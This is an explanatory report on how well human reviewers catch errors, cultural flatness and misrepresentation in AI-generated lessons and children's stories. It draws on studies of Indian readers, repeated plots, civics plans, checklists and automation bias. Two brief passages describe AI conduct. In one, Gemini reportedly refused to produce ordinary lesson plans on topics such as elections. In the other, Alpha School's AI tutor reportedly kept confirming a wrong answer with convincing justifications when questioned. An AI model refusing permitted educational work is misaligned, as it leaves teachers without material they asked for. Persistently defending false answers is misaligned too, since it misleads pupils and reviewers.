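Specialists miss things as well. Dahlkemper and colleagues asked physics staff to check their correct answers before the survey. One expert's comments led them to add a missing condition to the answer about rolling motion. Another rejected the answer about the paper scraps but admitted to rushing and probably misreading the question. After the main survey had started, a pilot participant pointed out that the same answer used the term "centrifugal force" imprecisely. These were short texts in the experts' own field. Specialists can also approve an error they would have recognised if they had read more slowly, because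 of inattention and trust in machines rather than a lack of knowledge.

Specialists also have a weakness, because people who understand something find it hard to remember what was difficult about it. Education researchers call this the expert blind spot. A mathematician may leave out a step because it seems obvious, or approve a correct explanation that a ten-year-old would not understand.

Reviewers often miss problems in definitions. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024), students training to be physics teachers used ChatGPT to help plan lessons on energy and power for 7th-graders. ChatGPT defined energy as the ability to perform work. Physicists have long used this definition, and many would approve it without question. The trainees objected because it explains one technical term with another, and a 12-year-old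 who doesn't know what energy is won't know what "work" means in physics either.

They also asked ChatGPT which misconceptions pupils have about energy. The trainees found some of the items nonsensical and the list very incomplete. One thought the supposed belief that energy exists only as electricity was far too easy to refute to be much of an obstacle. The trainees realised that they needed research on pupils' misconceptions to get a fuller picture. Someone who knows only physics would find such a list hard to check, because every item is supposed to be false. They would have to judge whether children really believe each one, which physics textbooks usually don't cover.

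The trainees' criteria, which included clarity and correctness, probably helped them notice these faults. The study didn't compare the trainees with physicists or experienced teachers, so it can't measure what one group would miss and another would catch. But the trainees, who had some training in teaching, did find faults that a check of the physics alone could miss.

On the page about the bulb, the physicist would delete the sentence saying that current is used up and might replace it with "the current is the same at every point in a series circuit". This is correct, but a child who has just watched a battery go flat will want to know what ran out. Once someone has told the class teacher about the error, she might suggest comparing the current to a bicycle chain, which goes round and turns the wheel without being used up. She would then need the physicist to tell her how far the comparison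 holds.

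## Can reviewers notice culturally flat or misrepresented content?

A physicist and a class teacher can check a sentence about a light bulb against a textbook, but they have much less to check against when an AI model writes a story set in a country where neither has lived. Such a story can be culturally flat or can misrepresent the culture, and a reviewer who is good at finding one of these problems may be unable to find the other.

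A cultural misrepresentation is a wrong, outdated or stereotyped detail about a culture, which a cultural insider can point to in a single text. Culturally flat content treats cultures as interchangeable, for example by reusing one plot with the names and foods swapped. It may contain no wrong details, and people usually notice the flatness only when they read several stories together.

### Three stories with one plot

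Suppose a publisher asks an AI model for picture-book stories from around the world. Three of the outlines, all invented here, look like this:

- In Norway, Ingrid's neighbours are too busy for the midsummer bonfire. Her grandmother tells her about the bonfires of long ago. Ingrid knocks on every door, everyone brings wood, and they eat sour cream porridge together.
- In Ghana, Naa's neighbours in Accra are too busy for the Homowo festival. Her grandfather tells her about the festivals of long ago. Naa knocks on every door, everyone brings a drum, and they eat kpokpoi, a dish of steamed maize, together.
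- In Mexico, Diego's neighbours are too busy for the Day of the Dead. His grandmother tells him about the altars of long ago. Diego knocks on every door, everyone brings marigolds, and they eat sweet bread together.

The publisher sends each outline to a reviewer who grew up in the country it depicts. All three reviewers reasonably approve, because the festivals and foods are real. If Diego's family had put up its altar at Easter, the Mexican reviewer could have corrected the date in seconds. Correcting a detail like that would not fix the plot the outlines share, and none of the reviewers knows the plot is shared because each has seen only one outline.

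Sending each story to a reviewer from the culture it depicts is a sensible way to find misrepresentations, but it means that nobody reads the whole set. If half the stories in a large library share one plot, a reviewer who reads a single story can't notice the repetition. A reviewer who reads five at random has about an 81% chance of encountering the plot at least twice, and one who reads ten has about a 99% chance, though either could still fail to notice the repetition.

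*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) shows what a less interchangeable story might look like. In the flat version, a boy buys a snack, gets too much change and returns it. He can be Mark with a sandwich in Chicago or Biren with a samosa in Bangalore. In the other version, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai. He is tired and almost home after a slow trip through traffic when he finds a passenger's bag, and he turns back. Here the setting affects the plot, because the traffic makes it harder for Biren to do the honest thing.

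### What Indian readers found in 540 stories

The most detailed evidence on misrepresentation comes from India. *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) first asked 24 people, recruited through an Indian academic institution, what AI-written stories get wrong about their cultures. Nine took part in group discussions and 15 worked alone. GPT-4 wrote stories in English about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in the participants' home regions. Participants highlighted passages that seemed wrong or misleading and explained why. The researchers sorted the comments into 18 types, then merged these into seven categories.

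| Category | What the story said | What the participant objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sold chicken tikka | Selling meat there would violate religious customs |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations filled the streets of Pune for a wedding | One family's wedding wouldn't take over a city |
| Cliché | Every South Indian household drinks filter coffee | Many people there prefer tea |
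| Oversimplification | A meal included "Kolkata fish curry" | The city has many fish dishes with their own names |
| Factual error | A boy rode a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic error | A girl called her aunt "Phuphaji" | The word means the husband of a father's sister |
| Logical error | A conductor sold a ticket on a school bus | School buses don't use tickets |

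An outsider could catch some of these faults. Anyone who knows how a school bus works might question the ticket, and a map would help them check the desert. But a reviewer from Manchester would have little reason to doubt the filter coffee.

Bhagat and colleagues then used the categories in a much larger test with 108 readers from 71 cities, towns and villages, all native speakers of the Indian language they read in. After an hour's training, each reader read five stories set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the stories from prompts about subjects such as a trip to a market, a wedding or a teenager's school project. None of the prompts specified a children's story.

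The readers marked 2,925 passages, an average of 5.42 per story, and found at least one fault in 88% of the stories. These figures cover all seven categories, so they include spelling mistakes and plot holes as well as cultural errors. Cultural inaccuracies were the most common fault in English, at 0.8 per story, while linguistic errors were the most common in the other languages. Most cultural inaccuracies concerned social practices, such as the order of events at a wedding. Factual errors were often about geography.

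Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil had 56% more faults than stories in English, and stories in nine languages with fewer digital resources, including Kannada and Odia, had about four times as many. This is consistent with the experience in Karnataka, where reviewers had to edit nearly every block of translated Kannada. Cultural inaccuracies were less common than in English, at 0.7 per story in the first group of languages and 0.4 in the second, but these stories also contained fewer cultural details to get wrong.

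A typical story set in a town or village with fewer than 100,000 people was slightly worse than one set in a city of at least a million, with one more fault. Cultural and factual errors rose the most, perhaps because the models' training data contains less about small towns.

Only one person read each story, so we don't know how many faults a second reader from the same town would have added or rejected. The study also had no stories by human authors for comparison, and readers asked to mark anything wrong, awkward or clichéd might have marked plenty in an ordinary published book. The 88% figure is therefore evidence that insiders usually find something to object to, but it doesn't measure how much worse AI is than a human writer.

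Readers also rated how relatable each story was. Stories with more faults tended to get lower ratings, but the rank correlation was weak (−0.27). An insider can like a story overall and still find several errors in it, so a publisher should ask insiders to mark the passages with errors as well as judge the whole story.

The models often seemed to have correct information that their stories didn't reflect. Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into 1,683 quiz questions, such as which flower people traditionally offer to a particular goddess. The models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. A reviewer who doubts a detail could therefore ask the model directly and often get the right answer. But the model's answers are a poor reference standard because about a quarter are wrong even in English.

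Counting faults can also favour culturally flat stories. Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults per story of the six models (3.5, compared with 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro), so a publisher that wanted the fewest corrections would choose it. But Llama's stories contained about 46 culturally specific items on average, such as foods, clothes and rituals, while Gemini's contained about 87. Llama also misrepresented a larger share of these items (8.6%, compared with 4.5% for Gemini). GPT-4.1 did the counting, so these figures are approximate.

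None of the seven categories covers a repeated plot. The 108 readers marked passages within one story at a time, so they had no passage to highlight for a plot that appeared in every story. The researchers had planned to ask in the group discussions whether the stories were similar.

### One plot for 236 countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) found a repeated plot by reading many stories together. In January 2025, they had gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. They asked for a 1,500-word "potential Norwegian story", changing the nationality for each country, and didn't ask for children's stories.

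In the usual plot, the main character lives in or returns to a small town that has lost touch with its traditions, and she revives it by organising a festival or another community event. In the American stories, she has often left a stressful city job. In the Norwegian ones, she meets a forest spirit who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. In one story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their phones until the hero organises a festival and teaches them traditional dances.

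The Norwegian stories had both kinds of fault. Many heroines were called Freya, a very rare name in Norway today, and lived in deep pine forests beside fjords, where such forests don't usually grow. A Norwegian reviewer could rename Freya and move the forest, but the plot would still be un-Norwegian. In the country's best-known folk tales, a boy called Askeladden leaves home, outwits his opponents, and wins a princess and half the kingdom, rather than going back to organise a festival.

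Rettberg and Wigers write that a single story appears to be about a specific person in a specific situation, but that reading the stories together shows this is an illusion. They found that the content started to repeat after about ten stories per country. This gives a rough idea of how many stories a reviewer might need to read, although it comes from one model and one prompt.

Nobody counted how many of the 11,800 stories followed the plot. The researchers read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, sampled others and used word counts for the rest. Some stories didn't fit, such as a few Indian ones in which the hero wants to leave the village to get an education. Rettberg and Wigers also ask whether their prompt caused some of the similarity, since a request for a "Norwegian story" may well lead a model to write about Norwegian traditions. This version of the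 paper came out before peer review.

### Hiding the names and foods

Bhatt and colleagues asked five older models to write children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, and together they produced more than 600,000.

The researchers wanted to know what would be left if they took out the words that gave away the nationality. They first scored how strongly each word was associated with each nationality:

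score = ln[*p*(word, nationality) ÷ (*p*(word) × *p*(nationality))] ÷ −ln *p*(word, nationality)

Here, *p*(word, nationality) is the probability that a word picked at random from all the stories is the given word and comes from a story for the given nationality. The score is 0 if the word is no more common in that nationality's stories than elsewhere, and it rises as the word becomes more concentrated in them. "Arjun" scores highly for India, while "happy" should score close to 0 for every nationality.

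They then trained another model to predict the nationality from the full story. On GPT-4o Mini's stories it was nearly always right, scoring 0.968 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.005. They hid the most strongly associated words, 1% of the vocabulary at a time, until the predictions were no better than chance. For GPT-4o Mini this took 11%. Hiding words at random reduced the accuracy much more slowly.

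When names and sports are hidden, a story about Timmy, who loved playing baseball, and one about Arjun, who loved playing cricket, can both become a story about someone who loved playing something. The phrase "There lived a young boy named", followed by a hidden name, appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, and a child "became a role model" in stories for 192.

Finally, the researchers compared pairs of stories on the same topic. One measure was the percentage of distinct four-word sequences in the two stories that appeared in both.

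| Model | Vocabulary hidden | Shared sequences across nationalities, full stories | Shared sequences across nationalities, words hidden | Shared sequences within a nationality, words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

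Hiding the words raised the similarity between nationalities by 26% to 67%, depending on the model. Hiding the same number of random words gave lower similarity, so the blanks alone don't explain the rise.

These stories are still far from copies of one another. Even with the words hidden, two GPT-4o Mini stories for different nationalities shared only 2.1% of their four-word sequences. Two stories for the same nationality shared 2.5% (last column), so changing the nationality altered the rest of the wording only slightly more than asking for another story did.

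The method compares wording, so it can't detect whether two stories have the same plot in different words. It can also miss real differences. The guessing model was trained on full stories, where a name or a city usually gave the answer away, so it could usually guess correctly without learning subtler signs. It might fail on the masked stories even if they contained such signs, and the higher similarity within a nationality suggests that they contained some. Bhatt and colleagues present their results as evidence of a shared template, which seems right for the repeated phrases but is less certain for plots and values.

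Some of the hidden words were also a problem in themselves. Bhatt and colleagues compared them with a list of known stereotypes and found matches for 61 countries. The matching words were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, and neutral or inoffensive on average for the other 42. An insider could object to an offensive word in a single story, so this part of the study is about misrepresentation.

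To run a rough version of the test by hand, a publisher can blank out the names, places and foods in a dozen stories and compare what is left. This takes no knowledge of the cultures shown. Ingrid, Naa and Diego's stories would look alike to any careful reader, although only someone who knows Accra could suggest a better plot for Naa.

### Whose history is in a civics lesson

A lesson can also leave groups of people out. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, using a Massachusetts eighth-grade civics course (ages about 13 to 14). In August 2024, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for two lesson plans on each of the course's 53 standards, one ordinary and one "highly interactive". Gemini refused some topics, including elections, which left 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

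The researchers rated each activity on a four-level scale developed by James Banks, a scholar of multicultural education:

1. Contributions: the activity mentions individual heroes or holidays.
2. Additive: it adds content about other groups but leaves the main story unchanged.
3. Transformation: students learn how different groups experienced events.
4. Social action: students do something about a social problem.

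An activity without specific examples got no rating, even if it used the term "civil rights".

Trust and colleagues found no multicultural content in 94% of the activities. Of the 142 activities in their breakdown, 137 were classed as additive, four as contributions, one as transformation and none as social action. A ChatGPT plan on political courage covered the positions of Presidents Lincoln and Kennedy on civil rights but named no Black civil rights leaders. Another, on equal protection for race, gender and disability, left out the Americans with Disabilities Act.

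Every fact in those plans could be correct, so a reviewer who checks only what is on the page would pass them, much as a reviewer could have passed the incomplete learning objectives in Karnataka.

The 94% refers to activities, and the average plan had about seven. If one of the seven covered women's suffrage in depth, the other six could still count as activities without multicultural content. Trust and colleagues don't report how many whole plans had none. Warm-up questions, closing discussions and some of the standards on how state government works leave little room for such content. The prompts were also very short and didn't ask for diverse perspectives, although the researchers chose them because most of the ten teachers they consulted said they would write similar prompts.

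Using a single framework also limits the results. Banks's scale ranks how deeply a lesson engages with different groups but doesn't measure accuracy, so an activity could rate highly while misrepresenting the group it describes. The researchers focused on civil rights and marginalised groups in the United States. A reviewer who wanted lessons to reflect the countries that pupils' families come from might rate the same plans differently.

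The ratings also leave room for judgement. The only activity rated at the transformation level told students to consider future directions for civil rights activism and policy, but another reader might say that it doesn't show anyone's experience. The four researchers settled disagreements over ratings by discussion and don't report how often they agreed beforehand.

The plans were also repetitive. They followed much the same sequence whether the topic was the three branches of government or political protest, and 15 of Gemini's plans used the same activity, in which students invent a scenario and analyse it. A teacher who asks for only one plan cannot see this repetition, though her pupils may notice it after a few weeks.

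### How well human judges do

None of these studies tested whether the judges were right. Test publishers can check their own reviewers' judgments because they have pupils' answers. Suppose that, among pupils who scored 30 out of 40 on a maths test, 80% of city children but only 55% of rural children correctly answered a question about underground trains. Since both groups had the same overall score, something about the question may have put the rural children at a disadvantage. Statisticians call this differential item functioning. The publisher can then check whether its fairness reviewers had predicted the problem.

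Reviewers don't seem to be very good at noticing culturally flat or misrepresented content. In a 1980 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Sandoval and Mary Patricia Miille asked Black, Mexican American and white university students to pick out the questions in a children's intelligence test that were harder for minority children. The students couldn't identify them accurately, and their own ethnic background made no difference. They weren't trained reviewers, but later studies have also tended to find weak agreement between trained reviewers' judgments and the statistics on question difficulty.

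Fairness reviewers can still be useful, because a question can insult a group of children without being any harder for them, and statistics on right answers won't show that. Groups can also perform differently on a question because their schools taught them different things, which isn't necessarily a flaw in the question. The experiment is better evidence against relying on reviewers to predict how children will perform than against asking them what is inaccurate or offensive. It is also another reason to try questions with pupils, as national tests do.

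Stories have no right answers to analyse, so the evidence on them comes mostly from individual cases. General reviewers praised two well-known American picture books, both by human authors, that members of the culture depicted later criticised.

*Arrow to the Sun*, Gerald McDermott's retelling of a Pueblo story, won the 1975 Caldecott Medal, the main American prize for picture-book illustration. In the book, a boy must survive four kivas filled with lions, serpents, bees and lightning. Debbie Reese, a scholar of children's literature from Nambé Owingeh, a Pueblo in New Mexico, later objected that kivas are places for ceremony and teaching, not for dangerous trials. Someone who knows what a kiva is can easily point out this kind of misrepresentation (see the table above), but someone judging the pictures is very unlikely to notice it.

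The second case is closer to flatness. *A Fine Dessert* (2015), by Emily Jenkins and Sophie Blackall, shows four families in four centuries making the same blackberry dessert. The New York Times named it one of the best illustrated children's books of the year. The family in 1810 is an enslaved mother and daughter on a South Carolina plantation, who smile as they work and then hide in a closet to lick the bowl. Many Black readers and librarians, among others, objected that this made slavery look pleasant. Jenkins apologised and gave her fee to a charity that promotes diversity in children's books. Blackall defended the smiles as a moment of tenderness between the two.

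The repeated scene shows children well how kitchen tools have changed. It suited three of the families but misrepresented life on the plantation. An AI model that fits one cheerful plot to 193 nationalities is likely to make the same mistake, for example by having a child in a war zone organise a festival.

People remember these two books because the later criticism differed so much from the reviews. We can't infer from them how often general reviewers miss such faults, or how many books a cultural insider would also have approved.

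### When insiders disagree

Some people defended *A Fine Dessert*, and insiders often disagree about much smaller things. One of the Indian readers marked a lunch that included dosas as a mistake, because people traditionally eat them for breakfast. Another reader from the same state might eat dosas for lunch. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that one participant may see an inaccuracy where another doesn't.

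When two people independently checked the same question from their quizzes, they agreed 82% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 69% of the time on whether there was only one right answer. These were short questions about single facts, so agreement on whether a whole scene is a cliché would probably be lower.

A publisher can look up the date of a festival, but if reviewers disagree about when people eat dosas, it may just be that customs vary. In that case, the author can write that this family eats them for lunch.

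No single person can speak for a culture. The people whose comments produced the seven categories were about 24 on average and all came from one academic institution. They may have known a lot about student life in Bengaluru and much less about a farming family's wedding. Age, religion, caste and class can all affect what an insider knows, and someone who left a country 20 years ago may remember customs that have since changed. If the publisher recorded that a woman who grew up in Pune checked the wedding scene, that would be more accurate than recording that the story had "Indian approval".

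Bhatt and colleagues suggest that lived experience may not be enough to judge plots and values. Someone who grew up in Norway can tell that Freya is an odd name, but may not have thought about how Norwegian stories usually work. A folklorist or a children's librarian might judge the stories better. Their suggestion is plausible, but the study didn't test it because it used no human judges.

Simplicity can also be a virtue in a book for young children. A four-year-old in Leeds may need only "fish curry", even if a reader in Kolkata would like to know which one. But simplicity is a weak excuse for errors, since the accurate version is often just as short. "They put up the altar in November" is no harder to read than "They put up the altar at Easter".

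Shared plots aren't always a fault either. Many cultures have their own version of Cinderella, and small children like repetition. A story written for an Indian child doesn't have to be about India. Bhatt and colleagues accept that swapping names and places can be right when the aim is to make the same content more familiar.

The reviewer needs to know what the stories are for. If the publisher wants children in three countries to practise the same 50 words, it can reasonably give the characters Ingrid, Naa and Diego the same plot. But if it sells the set as a way to learn how people live in Norway, Ghana and Mexico, a reviewer who has read all three stories should send them back for revision.

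## When does review become a checkbox, and do the rules prevent it?

A reviewer who knows that a bulb doesn't use up current can still approve a page that states it does, if they are in a hurry or assume somebody else has checked. The form the reviewer filled in strongly affects whether anyone finds out later.

### A tick beside "accurate"

Imagine Learning, an American curriculum company, has a checklist called the *Lesson Plan Evaluation Framework* for teachers who write lesson plans with AI. It has more than a dozen questions, including "Are the facts, examples, and explanations accurate?" Teachers tick off each question and add notes if they need to correct something. At the end they mark the plan "Ready to Use", "Use with Revisions" or "Not Ready".

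Suppose a Year 5 teacher uses this checklist on the page about lighting a bulb. She shares the page's misconception about current, so she ticks the box in good faith. She hasn't opened a textbook, and the form didn't require her to. A physicist who had checked every sentence of a correct page against a source would have left the same tick.

The next question is "Are there any potential misconceptions or errors?" A tick there could mean that the teacher looked for errors or that she found some. The instructions suggest the first, since teachers tick each question as they go. But then the tick beside "accurate" also means only that she thought about accuracy.

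The framework belongs to a training module, and it may be a good way to get teachers to think about a plan before they use it. The trouble starts if a school files the completed forms as proof that its lessons are accurate. To serve as proof, a form needs room for the claim, the source and the change. For the bulb page, it might look like this:

| Claim in the lesson | Source compared | Change made |
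|---|---|---|
| The bulb uses up some of the current | Class textbook, circuits chapter: the current is the same on both sides of the bulb | Rewrote the sentence |
| Copper lets current through | Class textbook, materials chapter: agrees | None |
| Galvani built the first battery in 1800 | Encyclopaedia entry on the battery: Volta | Changed the name |
| The other bulb gets brighter | Worked through the question: the gap stops the current | Changed the key from (b) to (a) |

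A reviewer can still invent an entry on this form, but a colleague who checks the textbook will find out within a minute or two, which isn't possible with a false tick.

The longer form has weaknesses too. The reviewer decides which claims to list and may leave out any that seem obviously true. An editor can prevent this by requiring a row for every factual statement, but even the page about the bulb, which a child reads in one minute, has about eight of them. At two minutes each, checking them would take about a quarter of an hour.

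### Where checklists work

Checklists have worked well in places where mistakes matter a great deal. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. Before the first cut, the team confirms aloud the patient's identity, the part of the body being operated on, and whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and major complications from 11% to 7%. They compared each hospital only with its own past, so other improvements may account for some of the change.

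The same checklist did much less in Ontario, where hospitals had to report publicly on whether they used it. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results before and after 101 hospitals adopted it. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in the great majority of operations. Some teams may have ticked the items without carrying them out, or these hospitals may already have been doing most of what was on the list, but the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

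Someone in the room can see the answer to each item on the surgical checklist. Many checks on a lesson are similar. Anyone can confirm that every question has an answer in the key, that no question appears twice, that the page numbers are right and that the publisher has a licence for each picture. These jobs are dull and easy to forget, so a checklist suits them well. One might have prevented some of the wrong page numbers and unlicensed images in Texas's Bluebonnet lessons.

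"Are the facts accurate?" is a different kind of item because it combines dozens of checks in one box, and some of them require knowledge the reviewer may not have. A publisher can replace part of it with statements about specific actions the reviewer took, such as "I answered each question before looking at the key" and "I wrote a page number beside each fact". These don't guarantee that the lesson is right, but a reviewer who hadn't done the work would have to lie to tick them, whereas our Year 5 teacher ticked "accurate" honestly.

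### The textbook with blank pages

Long before AI could write schoolbooks, people approved ones they hadn't read. In 1964, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that advised California on which textbooks to buy. He describes the experience in *Judging Books by Their Covers*, a chapter of his 1985 memoir.

Members of the commission normally gave copies of each book to teachers and administrators in their districts and collected their ratings. Feynman read all 300 pounds of books himself. At his first meeting, the others asked what he thought of one book in a set of three. He said the book depository had never sent it. A man from the depository explained that the publisher had missed the deadline and sent only covers with blank pages between them.

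Six of the ten members reported a rating for this book. Its average rating was slightly higher than those of the other two books in the set.

Feynman thought the raters were busy, assumed that plenty of others were reading the book, and put down some kind of number. The commission then averaged the numbers, which made them look respectable. He compared this to finding the length of the Emperor of China's nose by averaging guesses from people all over the country who have never seen him, which gives a precise-looking figure based on no observation. A lesson approved by an editor, a curator and a teacher has much the same problem if each of them relied on the others to check it.

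Feynman's review was substantive: he could give a reason for each of his ratings, down to the page. He says he never found out why the others rated anything as they did. Their work was close to checkbox review, although they had put a lot of effort into handing out books and collecting reports.

A later episode shows that subject knowledge alone doesn't solve this. Feynman looked at a science book that asked what makes a wind-up toy go, and then a boy on a bicycle, and answered "Energy makes it go" each time. He objected that a child learns only a word from this, much as the trainee physics teachers objected to ChatGPT's definition of energy. His replacement on the commission replied that 65 engineers at an aircraft company had approved the book, and the board adopted it. We can't tell from the number of approvals how any of the engineers reviewed the book. Feynman suspected that some of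 them were poor engineers, but good engineers may also have approved it after skimming it or checking only for false statements.

This is one man's account, written to entertain about 20 years after the event, and it doesn't include the other members' side. Some of the people who rated the blank book may have seen the two finished ones and given the whole set a single score. That would be more understandable, but the commission would still have had a rating for a book that nobody had read.

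### More drafts than anyone can read

AI models can produce drafts much faster than anyone can check them, whereas Feynman's colleagues received books only as fast as people could write them.

Suppose a model writes 600 quiz questions overnight. The reviewer needs about four minutes to check one properly:

- half a minute to answer it before looking at the key
- two minutes to find the right page of the textbook
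- one minute to consider whether a child could defend another option
- half a minute to write down what she did

A reviewer who needs four minutes to check each question properly would need 40 hours for a batch of 600. If the publisher gives her one seven-hour day, she has 42 seconds per question. She can check 105 questions properly and leave 495 unchecked, or she can read all 600 quickly and tick them. If the form has no box for "not checked", she can finish the batch on time only by ticking every question.

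The publisher also has a financial reason to prefer checkbox review. If a person takes six minutes to write a question, 600 questions take 60 hours. Using AI drafts with a full check takes 40 hours, which saves 20, while just ticking the drafts off takes seven, which saves 53. The weaker the check, the more time the AI seems to save. The publisher sees that saving at once, but a wrong answer key may go unnoticed for months. Teachers face the same choice on a smaller scale, and the interviews in Punjab found that some have far less time for checking than others.

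Reviewers also find it hard to keep looking for errors that rarely turn up. If 0.5% of the 600 questions in a batch are wrong, the batch contains about three errors, and there is a 61% chance that the first 100 questions contain none. A reviewer who has checked 100 questions against the textbook and found nothing may reasonably start to doubt that checking is worthwhile. If she then approves everything without reading it, about 597 of her 600 approvals will still be correct.

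Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. People can also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching for a tool among pictures of other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. I know of no such experiment on people who review lessons, and reading a quiz differs from searching a picture, so these figures suggest a risk for reviewers but don't measure it.

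### Agreeing with what is already there

A reviewer also starts from a finished draft, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. It affects trained people giving a second opinion. In the UK's breast screening service, two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the two agreed more often when the first reader was more experienced, and less often when the second was. The researchers found no harm to the service's results, but the second readings weren't fully independent.

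Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

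The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
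| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right. A clear difference appeared only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years' practice, got fewer than half of those cases right.

The size of the drop won't carry over to schools. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists saw an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how they would have done without one. They also couldn't look up the right category, whereas a teacher can check a textbook if something in a lesson seems doubtful.

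Two other experiments found that expertise gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology trainees on cancer cases, while the accuracy of advanced trainees stayed about the same.

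All three studies found that people who knew less about the task were easier to mislead, but their results differ on how easily experts were misled. Experience meant experience with that particular task, so a teacher with 20 years in the classroom who is checking her first lesson on electricity may resemble the inexperienced radiologists more than the veterans, though none of the studies tested teachers.

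Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name suggests. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. Reviewers may find a faulty worksheet from a respected colleague just as hard to reject as one from a chatbot.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers looked at cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. Their median detection rate was 71% working alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. Similarly, if a publisher uses one AI model to flag doubtful questions written by another, reviewers may look less carefully at the unflagged questions.

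People can still do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, also covered in Sánchez's review, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. A reviewer who follows a good AI will usually be right, but will be wrong when the AI is wrong, and those are the cases human review is supposed to catch.

### What is known about Alpha School

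Alpha School, an American network of private schools, has removed the final check that a teacher would normally make of a lesson. Its pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work with software that the company markets as an AI tutor. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the adults in the room, called guides, don't plan lessons or grade homework. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids* adds that they generally aren't trained educators. Any substantive review therefore has to happen before the material reaches the school.

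In early 2026, 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* drew on leaked documents and interviews with former employees to report that Alpha's AI was producing faulty lesson plans. According to internal documents, these plans sometimes did "more harm than good".

That phrase may have had a narrower meaning than it was given in the headlines. The Insider, a Russian-language news site that summarised the article, attributes it to one employee's note about badly written questions. The Insider also says the documents described questions that children could answer without reading the passage, as well as made-up content in at least 10% of the material. It doesn't explain how staff arrived at the 10%, or how much of that material children saw.

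Truthout's *AI School Praised by McMahon Reportedly Does “More Harm Than Good”* (2026) quotes other internal assessments. In one, an employee wrote that the AI tutor gave some wrong answers with convincing justifications. The employee questioned one answer several times, and the chatbot kept confirming the wrong option. The employee was right to be suspicious, but asking the same chatbot again was not an independent check.

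The documents suggest that people at Alpha were examining the material and recording its faults, which is more than ticking a box. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone fixed those faults before children used the lessons.

In a statement printed with WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), an Alpha spokesperson said the company "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology, privacy practices and approach to AI learning tools. The statement doesn't identify which claims the company considers inaccurate.

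Alpha has said so little in public about how it checks its content that an outsider can't tell whether its review is substantive. Scientific American reports that learning scientists work with software developers to train the models, and quotes a spokesperson who said the team spends its days "poking holes in everything constantly". This may well be true, but it leaves out who checks a given lesson, what they compare it with, and how many errors they find. When ProPublica and The Texas Tribune investigated the company in September 2026, it left most of their questions unanswered.

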